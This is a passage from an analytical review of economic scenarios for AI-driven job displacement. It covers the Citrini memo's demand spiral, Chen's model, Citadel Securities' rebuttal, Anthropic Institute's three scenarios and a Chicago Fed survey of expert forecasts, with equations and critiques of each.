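Citrini calls the cycle of layoffs, weaker spending and more layoffs a feedback loop "with no natural brake". That is a much stronger claim than saying that the loop exists. Suppose companies cut 100,000 jobs because of AI, and the lost spending leads other companies to cut g times as many, whose lost spending leads to a third round g times as large as the second. The total is

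100,000 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 100,000 / (1 − g).

If g is 0.4, the total is about 167,000 jobs, or 1.67 times the first round. If g is 0.9, the total is a million, or ten times the first round. A loop has no brake if g stays at 1 or more, because the rounds then stay the same size (at 1) or grow (above 1), and the total has no limit.

The value of g depends on how much households cut spending when they lose wages and how much companies cut payroll when they lose sales. For example, households might cut spending by only 60 cents for each dollar of lost wages, because they have savings and benefits and many find other work. If companies then cut payroll by 50 cents for each dollar of lost sales, g is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For g to reach 1 with the same household response, companies would have to cut payroll by $1.67 for each dollar of lost sales.

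Companies don't normally have a reason to do that. In Citrini's account, they do because a company under pressure buys AI that can replace far more staff than the fall in sales alone would justify. The story depends on this link more than any other, and Citrini supports it only with invented examples.

The two-year timeline is also a problem. Dismissed workers keep spending for two or three quarters, so a round might take six months, and about four rounds would fit into two years. Even at g = 0.9, four rounds add up to only 3.4 times the first one, about a third of the eventual total. For unemployment to rise in that time from about 4.3%, its level when the memo came out, to 10.2%, the first round would have to add 1.7 percentage points. In a newsletter reply, *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas objects that the memo requires the economy to change at 10 to 12 times the pace of any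 precedent.

### Chen's formal model

A few weeks later, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) put much the same story into equations. Xupeng Chen, who works in electrical and computer engineering at New York University, doesn't cite the memo, but the paper uses the same mechanisms and the same term, "Ghost GDP". Chen describes the work as a stress test, meaning that it explores what would happen under harsh assumptions without claiming that they will come true.

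The central equation describes how the labour share changes over time:

change in labour share = −d·f − β·π + ρ

Here d is the fraction of automatable tasks that companies have automated, and f is the direct replacement of workers, which depends on how fast AI improves. The demand shortfall, π, is the gap between companies' expected and actual sales, and β measures how strongly companies react to it by replacing more workers. The last term, ρ, is reinstatement, the creation of new jobs. In the memo, dozens of old jobs disappear for each new one, such as AI safety researcher, so ρ is close to zero.

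If reinstatement is always larger than direct displacement, the labour share holds steady or rises. If displacement is larger but AI capability grows more slowly than a threshold rate g*, the labour share falls to a lower level and stays there. Above the threshold, the fall feeds on itself and the labour share heads for zero unless the government steps in. The threshold is

g* = [(1 − βc) / (βc)] × f′ × [1 + ρ / (d·f′)],

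where c is the fraction of wages that people spend and f′ is the sensitivity of displacement to AI progress. More reinstatement raises the threshold, so AI can improve faster without setting off the spiral.

Demand enters through a rule for consumption. If s is the labour share and Y is output, then

consumption = c·s·Y + (1 − c)·(1 − s)·Y.

Chen sets c at 0.85, so workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn and owners of capital spend 15. With a labour share of 56%, consumption is 54.2% of output. If the labour share falls to the memo's 46%, consumption falls to 47.2% of output, a drop of about 13% if output stays the same. Chen concedes that 15 cents is low, since studies find that owners spend 30 to 40. If owners spend 35 cents, the same fall in the labour share cuts consumption by about 8%, still more than the 5% fall in the 2007–2009 recession.

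Ghost GDP is output that doesn't reach households as wages. Chen measures it as the growth of output minus the growth of total wages, so if output grows 5% and wages grow 1%, Ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. In the model, this slows the circulation of money because owners spend less of each dollar than workers do. Money in the US circulated 36% more slowly in 2025 than in 1997, but most of that period came before modern AI. Chen accepts that AI could lower prices, letting households buy more even if their pay stagnates.

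For intermediaries, such as brokers and booking sites, the model splits the profit margin into a part that pays for a real service and a part that exists because comparing offers is tedious:

margin = m₀ + γ·φ

As AI improves, the friction φ shrinks and the margin falls towards m₀. A broker who charges 3%, of which one percentage point covers real work, would end up charging 1%. Chen is more cautious than Citrini about how far margins will fall. Licensing rules protect lawyers and insurance brokers. Stablecoins lack the fraud protection of cards, and converting them to or from ordinary money costs 0.5–1.5%.

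The credit calculation shows how a fall in income could turn good loans bad. In the model, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2.1% chance of default. That chance rises to 18% if income falls by 20%, and to 40% if income falls by 30%. Such defaults would become a banking problem only if the income losses lasted, hit many similar borrowers at once, and came when lenders couldn't or wouldn't change the loan terms.

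### The simulations and the threshold

Chen ran the model with AI capability growing at 5%, 20% and 40% a year and no government response. At 5%, the labour share declines gradually. At 20%, consumption falls by 5–12% over ten years, and at 40% it falls by 15–30%. Tripling the rate of reinstatement makes the decline at 20% growth much milder. When Chen drew all the parameters at random 2,000 times, reinstatement absorbed the displacement in the median draw, but about 14% of draws produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. The 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for the parameters, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a crisis.

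The simulations also don't match the theory. Chen presents 40% growth as the explosive case. With the paper's own values (β = 0.30, c = 0.85 and f′ = 0.15), the threshold before reinstatement is

(0.745 / 0.255) × 0.15 ≈ 0.44,

or 44% a year, and reinstatement raises it further. All three runs are below that, so by Chen's formula the labour share should settle at a new level in each of them. The proof has a similar fault, because its stability condition, as written, makes faster displacement stabilise the economy, the reverse of what Chen says about it. The calculations for consumption and default don't depend on the threshold, but the paper gives no reliable figure for how fast AI would have to improve to set off a spiral.

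In Chen's model, the depth of the crisis is proportional to the fall in the labour share minus government transfers, which arrive after a delay. With AI growing at 20% a year, transfers worth 10% of output that start within six months keep the labour share above 40%. If transfers are worth 3% of output and take more than two years to start, the labour share falls by more than 40%. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up, while interest-rate cuts and existing unemployment benefits work within months. By Chen's formula, fully offsetting a fall in the labour share from 56% to 40% would take transfers worth 16% of output, slightly more than the 15% deficits that Citrini recalls from the pandemic.

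The most useful part for planners is a list of eleven indicators, each with a result that would count against the model. Four of those results would have to hold through 2028, and the other seven have no date. Five of the indicators closely follow the memo's chain.

| Indicator | Result that would count against the model |
|---|---|
| Pay and unemployment in occupations exposed to AI | Faster wage growth or lower unemployment than in comparable occupations |
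| Software subscriptions | Revenue from existing customers stays above 110% of the previous level, and per-user pricing survives |
| Loans to software companies owned by private equity | Defaults below historical rates, with private valuations within 2 percentage points of public ones |
| Card payments | Stablecoins below 5% of card volume, with stable card fees |
| Mortgages of borrowers with top credit scores in technology cities | Late payments at or below the national average |

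Chen interprets past wage data as early support for the model. Across 22 groups of occupations, pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. However, the more exposed groups had also lagged between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Subtracting the earlier trend leaves a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.14).

### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply within days. Frank Flight wrote it, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

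Both sides make their living from markets, so neither can rely much on neutrality to support its arguments. Citrini sells research to investors, and Fortune (2026) reported van Geelen's claim that his own portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023. Shah is chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management and used to be an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Citadel Securities wrote for professional clients and stated that its note was not investment research.

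Flight's main objection is to how quickly AI spreads in the memo. New technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. AI might improve itself, but companies still have to reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Survey data also showed daily use of AI at work holding steady.

Chen's model also has an S-curve, though, so the shape of the curve doesn't settle the argument. With Chen's setting for the speed of diffusion, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 2.2 years. Flight's objection is strongest against this setting, because 2.2 years is extremely fast for changes to how companies work.

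Flight also argues that the rising cost of computing would stop the spiral. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. How soon that happens depends on the starting price. In Citrini, an AI agent replaces the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so the price would have to rise 75-fold to match her cost. If the agent needed $60,000 of computing a year, the price would only have to triple. Flight doesn't estimate the price, so it remains unclear whether this limit would take effect in time to stop the spiral.

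The rebuttal's most quoted figure is an 11% year-over-year rise in job postings for software engineers. Lichtenberg sets this against a memo that "insists" such jobs are already collapsing. But in the memo, layoffs begin in early 2026 and postings fall sharply only in November and December, so a February figure can't refute it. The rise still counts somewhat against the story, because coding agents made their big advance in late 2025 and programmers should be among the first to suffer.

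The last main argument is from accounting. Output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if AI raises output, at least one of them must rise too. Flight therefore says that measured output cannot rise while total demand collapses. The memo has real output falling for two quarters in 2027, which is consistent with a collapse in demand. But a year later Citrini writes that "the output is still there" and merely fails to reach households. That claim is open to Flight's objection, because if the output is still there, someone must be buying it.

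But the identity doesn't determine who does the spending. Companies could spend the money on data centres while households buy less, and total output would hold up even as shops and restaurants closed. Flight concludes that a lasting slump needs almost complete replacement of labour, no government response and hardly any new investment. Chen's consumption rule suggests that replacement could stop well short of complete and still cause a severe fall in household spending, if neither investment nor government made up the difference.

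The best reply to Citadel Securities is the Engels' pause, a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to this precedent. Flight may be right that industrial technology eventually made workers richer, but a worker with a mortgage can't wait decades for higher wages. The pause is a precedent for owners taking most of the gains for a long time, but not for the collapse within two years that Citrini's scenario requires.

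### The sell-off of 23 February

American shares fell on Monday, the day after the memo came out. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, with some of the largest losses among software and cybersecurity companies. Many reports partly blamed the memo. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) said it had "fueled a scare-trade selloff".

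The Supreme Court had also ruled against many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and over the weekend he announced a new 15% tariff on most imports. Semafor's *Stocks fall on US tariff uncertainty* (2026) attributed the falls to tariffs and noted that European shares dropped too. Anthropic had also announced new programming abilities for its coding agent, Claude Code, and Horner's *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (2026) linked that announcement to losses at IBM and Microsoft.

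The falls in individual share prices help a little to separate these causes. IBM fell 13%, but the memo doesn't mention IBM, so Anthropic's announcement is the better explanation. The investment firm KKR fell 9%, according to Linas. Citrini names KKR as one of the firms that bought life insurers, and a tariff on imports doesn't obviously hurt an asset manager that much. KKR's fall is the best evidence that the memo moved prices, though investors worried by Anthropic's news might also have sold shares in a company that had invested in software.

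FXStreet (2026) says that people cited the memo as the trigger for a sell-off in the middle of the London afternoon, but New York opens at that time, so all of the weekend's news would have affected prices then. The fall also wasn't unusual. *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*, a CNN report by Towfighi, called it the Dow's worst day in a month, which means that the index had done about as badly a month earlier without the memo. The *Financial Times*, as quoted by Fortune (2026), described the market as "looking for an excuse to fall". The memo probably hurt some of the companies it named, but this evidence doesn't show that it caused most of the fall in the index.

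Even a small effect raises the problem of reflexivity, in which a published projection influences the events it describes. The memo could therefore help cause the crisis it imagines. If investors sell software shares because they have read it, boards may cut staff to win investors back, and lenders may charge software companies higher interest. Some layoffs and defaults would then happen even if the AI couldn't do the work.

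The memo could also help prevent the crisis it describes. In a Bloomberg interview the next day, Shah called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. If Congress passed one and the crisis never came, the memo would look like a bad forecast even though it had done what its co-author wanted. An author would have to state in advance what they expect to happen if governments do nothing, so that readers could tell a successful warning from a mistaken one.

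By June 2026, the memo had done little to bring about its own predicted crisis through falling share prices. EconomicGreenfield's *Kevin Warsh's June 17, 2026 Press Conference* (2026) recorded the S&P 500 at about 7,500 that month, roughly 10% above its close on 23 February.

### The memo's 2026 at mid-year

That rise fits the memo, in which shares go up until October 2026 and the S&P 500 nears 8,000. From 7,500, the index had to rise another 7% to reach that level. In the memo, private credit also holds up until 2027, and MUFG (2026) described worries about private credit as having "come and gone" during the year.

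The job market fits the memo less well. Citrini described hiring as "anemic all year", but BMO calculated that American employers added an average of 114,000 jobs a month from January to May, compared with 10,000 a month in 2025. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, though KPMG (2026) attributed its fall mainly to people leaving the labour force, and described an economy with little hiring and little firing that was hard on new graduates. The memo's 2026 has similarly low hiring, but not the low firing.

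The productivity boom in Citrini's memo, in which output per hour grows at rates not seen since the 1950s, was also missing at the start of the year. According to Interactive Brokers' *Economic Update* (2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.6% in the first quarter, which leaves little room for such a boom while employment is rising. Consumer spending grew 1.4% and business investment grew 10.4%, as one would expect if AI spending were rising faster than household incomes, but households were still spending more.

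Data from the first half of the year can't test the memo's most precise claims for 2026, which concern October and later. These include the ServiceNow results and a fall in job openings to below 5.5 million in October, with about 1.7 unemployed people per opening. The job figures imply about 9.4 million unemployed people, or roughly 5.5% of a labour force of around 170 million. The unemployment rate would therefore have to rise by 1.3 percentage points in the four months after June, even though Citrini writes that the headline rate "did not blow out" that autumn.

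As of 14 June, Citrini itself wasn't expecting a slump. It told subscribers in *Macro Memo* (Citrini, 2026) that it remained "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and American shares.

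## The Anthropic Institute's model with three speeds of change

In the Citrini memo, unemployment of 10.2% comes with a recession and a stock-market crash. An economic model from September 2026 has a scenario with higher unemployment, 11.9% at the start of 2030, but output grows by 15% a year. Office workers suffer badly in both projections. The projections differ on output because the model assumes that somebody buys everything the economy can produce.

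The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model with an online tool that lets people enter their own assumptions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to turn assumptions about AI into figures for American output, wages, labour share and unemployment up to 2030. It describes three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme change) and gives no probabilities for them.

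### What the scenarios assume

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. They also divide workers into two groups. The first group works in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and makes up 62.4% of American workers. The second includes all other workers, such as electricians and cleaners. In the model, AI affects only the first group's tasks.

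AI takes over instances gradually, so a law firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it. The economists call it augmentation when AI helps a worker with an instance and automation when AI does the instance alone. The scenarios differ in seven numbers.

| Parameter | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, share of all work (weighted by pay) that AI can affect in 2030 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Starts at 0.14 in mid-2026, from a measure of Claude use by occupation |
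| d, share of those instances that people actually do with AI in 2030 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Starts at 0.10, from Census Bureau surveys of firms |
| a, productivity gain per instance in 2030, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Starts at 0.30–0.45, from field trials and leading firms |
| ψ, share of AI's instances that it does alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | About half of chats with Claude look like automation, and three-quarters of its use through other software |
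| ρ, new human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | About 0.5 in the United States from 1987 to 2017 |
| μ, effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 from records of past job changes |
| θ, share of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Assumption |

The 2030 values are assumptions. The starting points rest on data, but they also required some judgement. For example, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, but they used it for only some of their work, so the economists set d at 10%. For a, they made the cautious choice to use trial results, which are about a quarter of the gain Anthropic researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude, the AI system the company sells.

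Multiplying m by d gives the share of the economy's work that people do with AI. This share is 1.4% in mid-2026 and reaches 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030.

### Output, wages and the labour share

Total output Y combines the output of all the instances:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the output of one instance, ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, so tasks mostly complement each other. A hospital that writes its records more cheaply still needs someone to wash patients, so a growing share of its spending goes to that work.

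Each instance goes to a worker or to capital (machines, software and computing power), whichever is cheaper. The resulting rise in total factor productivity, output per unit of labour and capital combined, is roughly

s · m · d · a,

where s is the labour share before AI, 0.60. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than productivity, mainly because companies add capital.

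How easily they can add it determines how much of the gain workers get. In the model, the stock of capital grows by ε% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. The economists set ε at 3, half the long-run value from earlier research. If k is the rise in the rental price, then

change in the average wage ≈ m · d · a − (0.4 / 0.6) · k.

With unlimited capital, the rental price of capital would not rise (k would be zero), and wages in the substantial scenario would rise by about 5.5%. Instead, the rental price rises by 4.6%, so wages rise by only about 2%.

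The labour share depends on what AI does alone:

change in the log of the labour share ≈ −(1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d + (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a − (1 − σ)·(0.4 / 0.6)·k

For the substantial scenario, the three terms are −0.068, +0.020 and −0.015. They add up to about −0.062, which lowers the labour share from 60% to about 56%. The first term is large because capital receives all the pay for an automated instance, even if automation saves little. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and AI does it for $64, a 36% saving, as a = 0.45 implies. The lawyer loses the full $100 even though the client saves only $36. The positive term reflects the growing share of spending on work that still needs people.

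### Research

In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic research about 50 times faster by September 2027. In this model, by contrast, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. New ideas follow the rule

growth rate of ideas = ν · R / A^2.86,

where R is research spending, A is the stock of ideas and ν is a constant. The exponent, which comes from a study of American research productivity, means that ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Research spending takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, so it rises only as much as GDP does. If GDP is 5% higher, for example, ideas add at most 1.05% a year to productivity instead of 1.00%.

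The effect is small partly because research in this model can't improve AI. The gain *a* follows a path the economists chose in advance, and they acknowledge that any recursive self-improvement is "hard-coded" into it. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page for the online tool, the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. The model therefore takes recursive self-improvement, the main event of *AI 2027*, as an input and can't help anyone judge how likely it is.

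### From automated tasks to unemployment

When AI takes over cognitive work, employers need fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. If pay fell immediately to the level at which everyone could keep a job, there would be few layoffs. In the model, pay takes a year to fall halfway to that level, and employers lay people off in the meantime.

The unemployed can look for work in both groups, but they search less effectively outside their own. For jobs outside the cognitive occupations, the total search effort is

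S = unemployed from other occupations + μ · unemployed from cognitive occupations.

Korinek and colleagues estimated μ from job changes between 2010 and 2019. Among unemployed people who found work, 19% of those from cognitive jobs and 11% of those from other jobs changed groups. Those shares correspond to odds of 0.23 and 0.12, and μ is their geometric mean, √(0.23 × 0.12) ≈ 0.17. Managers and professionals changed groups less often, which supports a value near 0.09 for them. No direct evidence supports the extreme scenario's value of 0.04.

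Monthly hires depend on S and on the number of job openings, v:

hires = χ · S · v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

With this formula, hires cannot exceed either the number of searchers or the number of openings. The curvature ι is 1.27, a standard value, and χ is set to 0.76 so that employers fill about 65% of openings within a month in normal times. Next month's employment is this month's employment minus quits and layoffs, plus hires.

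The extreme scenario at the start of 2030 shows how this produces unemployment. AI is used for 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of the economy's work, which is 48% of cognitive work. It does 90% of that alone, so it has automated 27% of all work, or about 43% of cognitive work. On the remaining 3% of all work, AI helps workers and frees about a third of their labour. No new tasks appear, so in total workers are no longer needed for about 28% of the work they used to do.

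If people could change occupations instantly, the same workforce would spread over the remaining 72% of the work, so each part of that work would have 1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.39 times as many workers. Employment outside cognitive occupations would grow by 39%, from about 36% of the labour force to 50%, and cognitive employment would shrink by 23%.

But workers move slowly into other occupations. By 2030 in the model, cognitive employment has fallen by 21.5%, a loss equal to about 13% of the labour force, while unemployment has risen by about 8 percentage points, from 3.8% to 11.9%. Other occupations have therefore absorbed workers equal to only about 5% of the labour force. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) similarly reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones.

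### Why the scenarios end so far apart

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
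| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

People do 7.5 times as much work with AI in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of human tasks, (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d, is 27 times as large (27% of all work, compared with 1%). The loss rises more than AI use because, in the extreme scenario, AI works alone more often (ψ) and creates no new tasks for people (ρ). With the modest scenario's values for ψ and ρ and the extreme scenario's fast progress, the net loss would be only 7.5%.

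The three scenarios thus assume that faster AI is also more disruptive. None of them has very capable AI that mostly helps people, although users of the online tool can create such a scenario. Peter McCrory, one of the model's five creators, said at a Harvard event in September that Anthropic's data so far looked more like AI helping skilled workers than wholesale automation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026). If that continued as AI improved, the three scenarios would be a poor guide.

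Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were growing. For the labour share, changes are a better comparison than levels, because the model starts from a conventional 60%, whereas Axios reported a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

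In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as without AI, because workers get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Capital income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive workers. The country could afford it, since everyone else would still be more than 20% better off, but they note that transfers on that scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

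### What the American public expects

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the project. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI for tasks it can do, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into values of m, d, a, ψ and μ. For example, someone who expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 got m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44. The 0.95 is there because they treated the eight tasks together as 95% of cognitive work.

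They then ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP is 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment is 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3% to 19%.

The match is partly a coincidence. In the median answers, people use AI for about 18% of work, compared with 12% in the substantial scenario, but AI does 47% of that work alone, compared with 75%. The economists also used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, including the creation of new tasks. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP or unemployment directly.

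The estimate of m depends heavily on the list of tasks. Cognitive workers' answers to the list implied that AI could do 71% of cognitive work by 2030. But when asked about their own jobs, they gave a median answer of only 27% of their working hours. That would make m about 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how exposed their own work is, or a list of famous tasks may make AI seem more capable than it is in an ordinary job. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the public expects substantial change.

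The Romanian report *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, from Mediafax, contrasted the survey result with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 10–20%. Only the extreme scenario comes close to that range.

### Capital supply and sticky wages

Korinek and colleagues tested two assumptions that all the scenarios share. The first is the supply of capital. Changing it affects GDP in the extreme scenario more than moving from the modest scenario to the substantial one does. With ε at 3, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9.7% higher. With ε at 1, GDP is 21% higher and the average wage is 9.2% lower. If capital is available without limit at the old price, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage is 30% higher.

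The economists acknowledge that their value of 3 for ε is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it by arguing that AI needs mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. But in the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the economy would have to add nearly two years' worth of GDP in capital in three and a half years. That is more than twice what it would normally invest in that period, and it comes on top of normal investment. A lower ε therefore seems more realistic for the extreme scenario, as does the fall in average wages that a lower ε produces.

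Workers can also do badly without extreme AI progress. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capability, adoption and productivity gains with the extreme scenario's automation share, slow job search and lack of new tasks, and set ε at 1. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but protecting the income of cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. A finance ministry should worry about this combination at least as much as about the extreme scenario, because it leaves so little of the gain for anything else.

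The other test varies how quickly cognitive workers' pay falls. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, it ends up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If only a tenth of the remaining adjustment happens each year, their pay is 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them are unemployed. Economists don't agree on how fast pay adjusts. The headline figure of nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed assumes a speed between these two. Korinek and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that pay cuts become more common in large, visible shocks.

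### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out financial crises, policy responses and weak demand. Korinek and colleagues write that it omits business cycles and financial disruption and can't produce a demand spiral, so it can't generate a crisis like the one Citrini describes. Anthropic's page also lists policy responses among the omissions. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) makes the same criticism about demand.

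The model contains no loans, so a bank cannot use it to estimate defaults. Its government only collects a tax to fund research. It pays no unemployment benefit, and there is no central bank to cut interest rates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that such fast growth would give governments options "that are unimaginable today". But governments would first have to tax the extra capital income, and the model does not estimate how long that would take or how much of the income would leave the country. Anthropic discusses policy separately, in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026).

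The model also understates how much individuals lose when they are displaced. In the model, a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas in the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10–20% of their pay. A labour ministry could still use the online tool to see how much unemployment would fall if workers switched jobs faster, but it would need other evidence on whether retraining helps them do so.

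Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, and it reduced the risk of bias by asking outside economists to comment on a draft. They included Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on output is slightly below the modest scenario's. After their comments, the team changed the model to let the return on capital rise and to give the two groups of workers separate wages. Anthropic didn't ask the reviewers to endorse the results, and it published several unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible.

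Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Whether they would depends partly on σ, the ease of substitution between tasks. If σ were above 1, as some studies estimate, cheaper AI-assisted work would raise demand enough to draw people into cognitive jobs, although automation would still push others out. Korinek and colleagues tested other values for capital supply and wage adjustment but published no such test for σ.

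Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, criticised forecasts of very fast growth on the day the model came out. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would simultaneously require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on what it produces, and AI-driven cyberattacks to do little harm to the economy. The extreme scenario assumes the fast automation and leaves out weak demand and cyberattacks, so it can't be used to answer these objections. Moll and Imas also list explosive progress from automated research as a condition, but the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any contribution from its research block.

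Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The extreme scenario's growth rate in 2030 is almost exactly 15%.

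## Expert forecasts conditional on AI progress

The Anthropic Institute gave no probabilities for its three scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports probabilities from a survey of economists, AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public. Respondents estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and forecast what would happen to the American economy in each case.

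Arguments about AI and the economy often mix up three questions: whether AI will become much more capable, what would happen to the economy if it did, and what governments should do about it. Two people may both forecast 3% growth even though one expects modest AI that companies adopt quickly and the other expects highly capable AI that few people use. Karger and colleagues asked the questions separately to distinguish between such views.

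### Who answered, and what they imagined

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took about eight hours to complete, and experts earned $100 an hour. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The team had hoped to recruit 50 famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but recruited two.

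The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the team gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups. One headline result is the economists' median forecast that, with rapid AI progress, 55% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. Without the weights, the forecast is 58%.

Respondents read long descriptions of what AI could do at the end of 2030.

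| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of one-day jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Rapid improvements to solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in months or even days |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels, and negotiating the book contract |
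| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do so as fast as most people in any American home | Wash up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay. The team told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or slow integration could still delay its use.

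For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, meeting at the end of 2030, would pick it most often as the best match for the real world. They then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally (taking every possibility into account) and then assuming each scenario in turn. For most of the main outcomes, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, unconditionally and assuming rapid progress. A 90th percentile of 5.5% for growth means the respondent sees a 10% chance of growth above 5.5%. The team checked the answers for contradictions, let respondents correct them, and took the median of each percentile separately.

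### What the economists forecast

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table shows their median forecasts, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
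| Total factor productivity growth per year, 2025–2029 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
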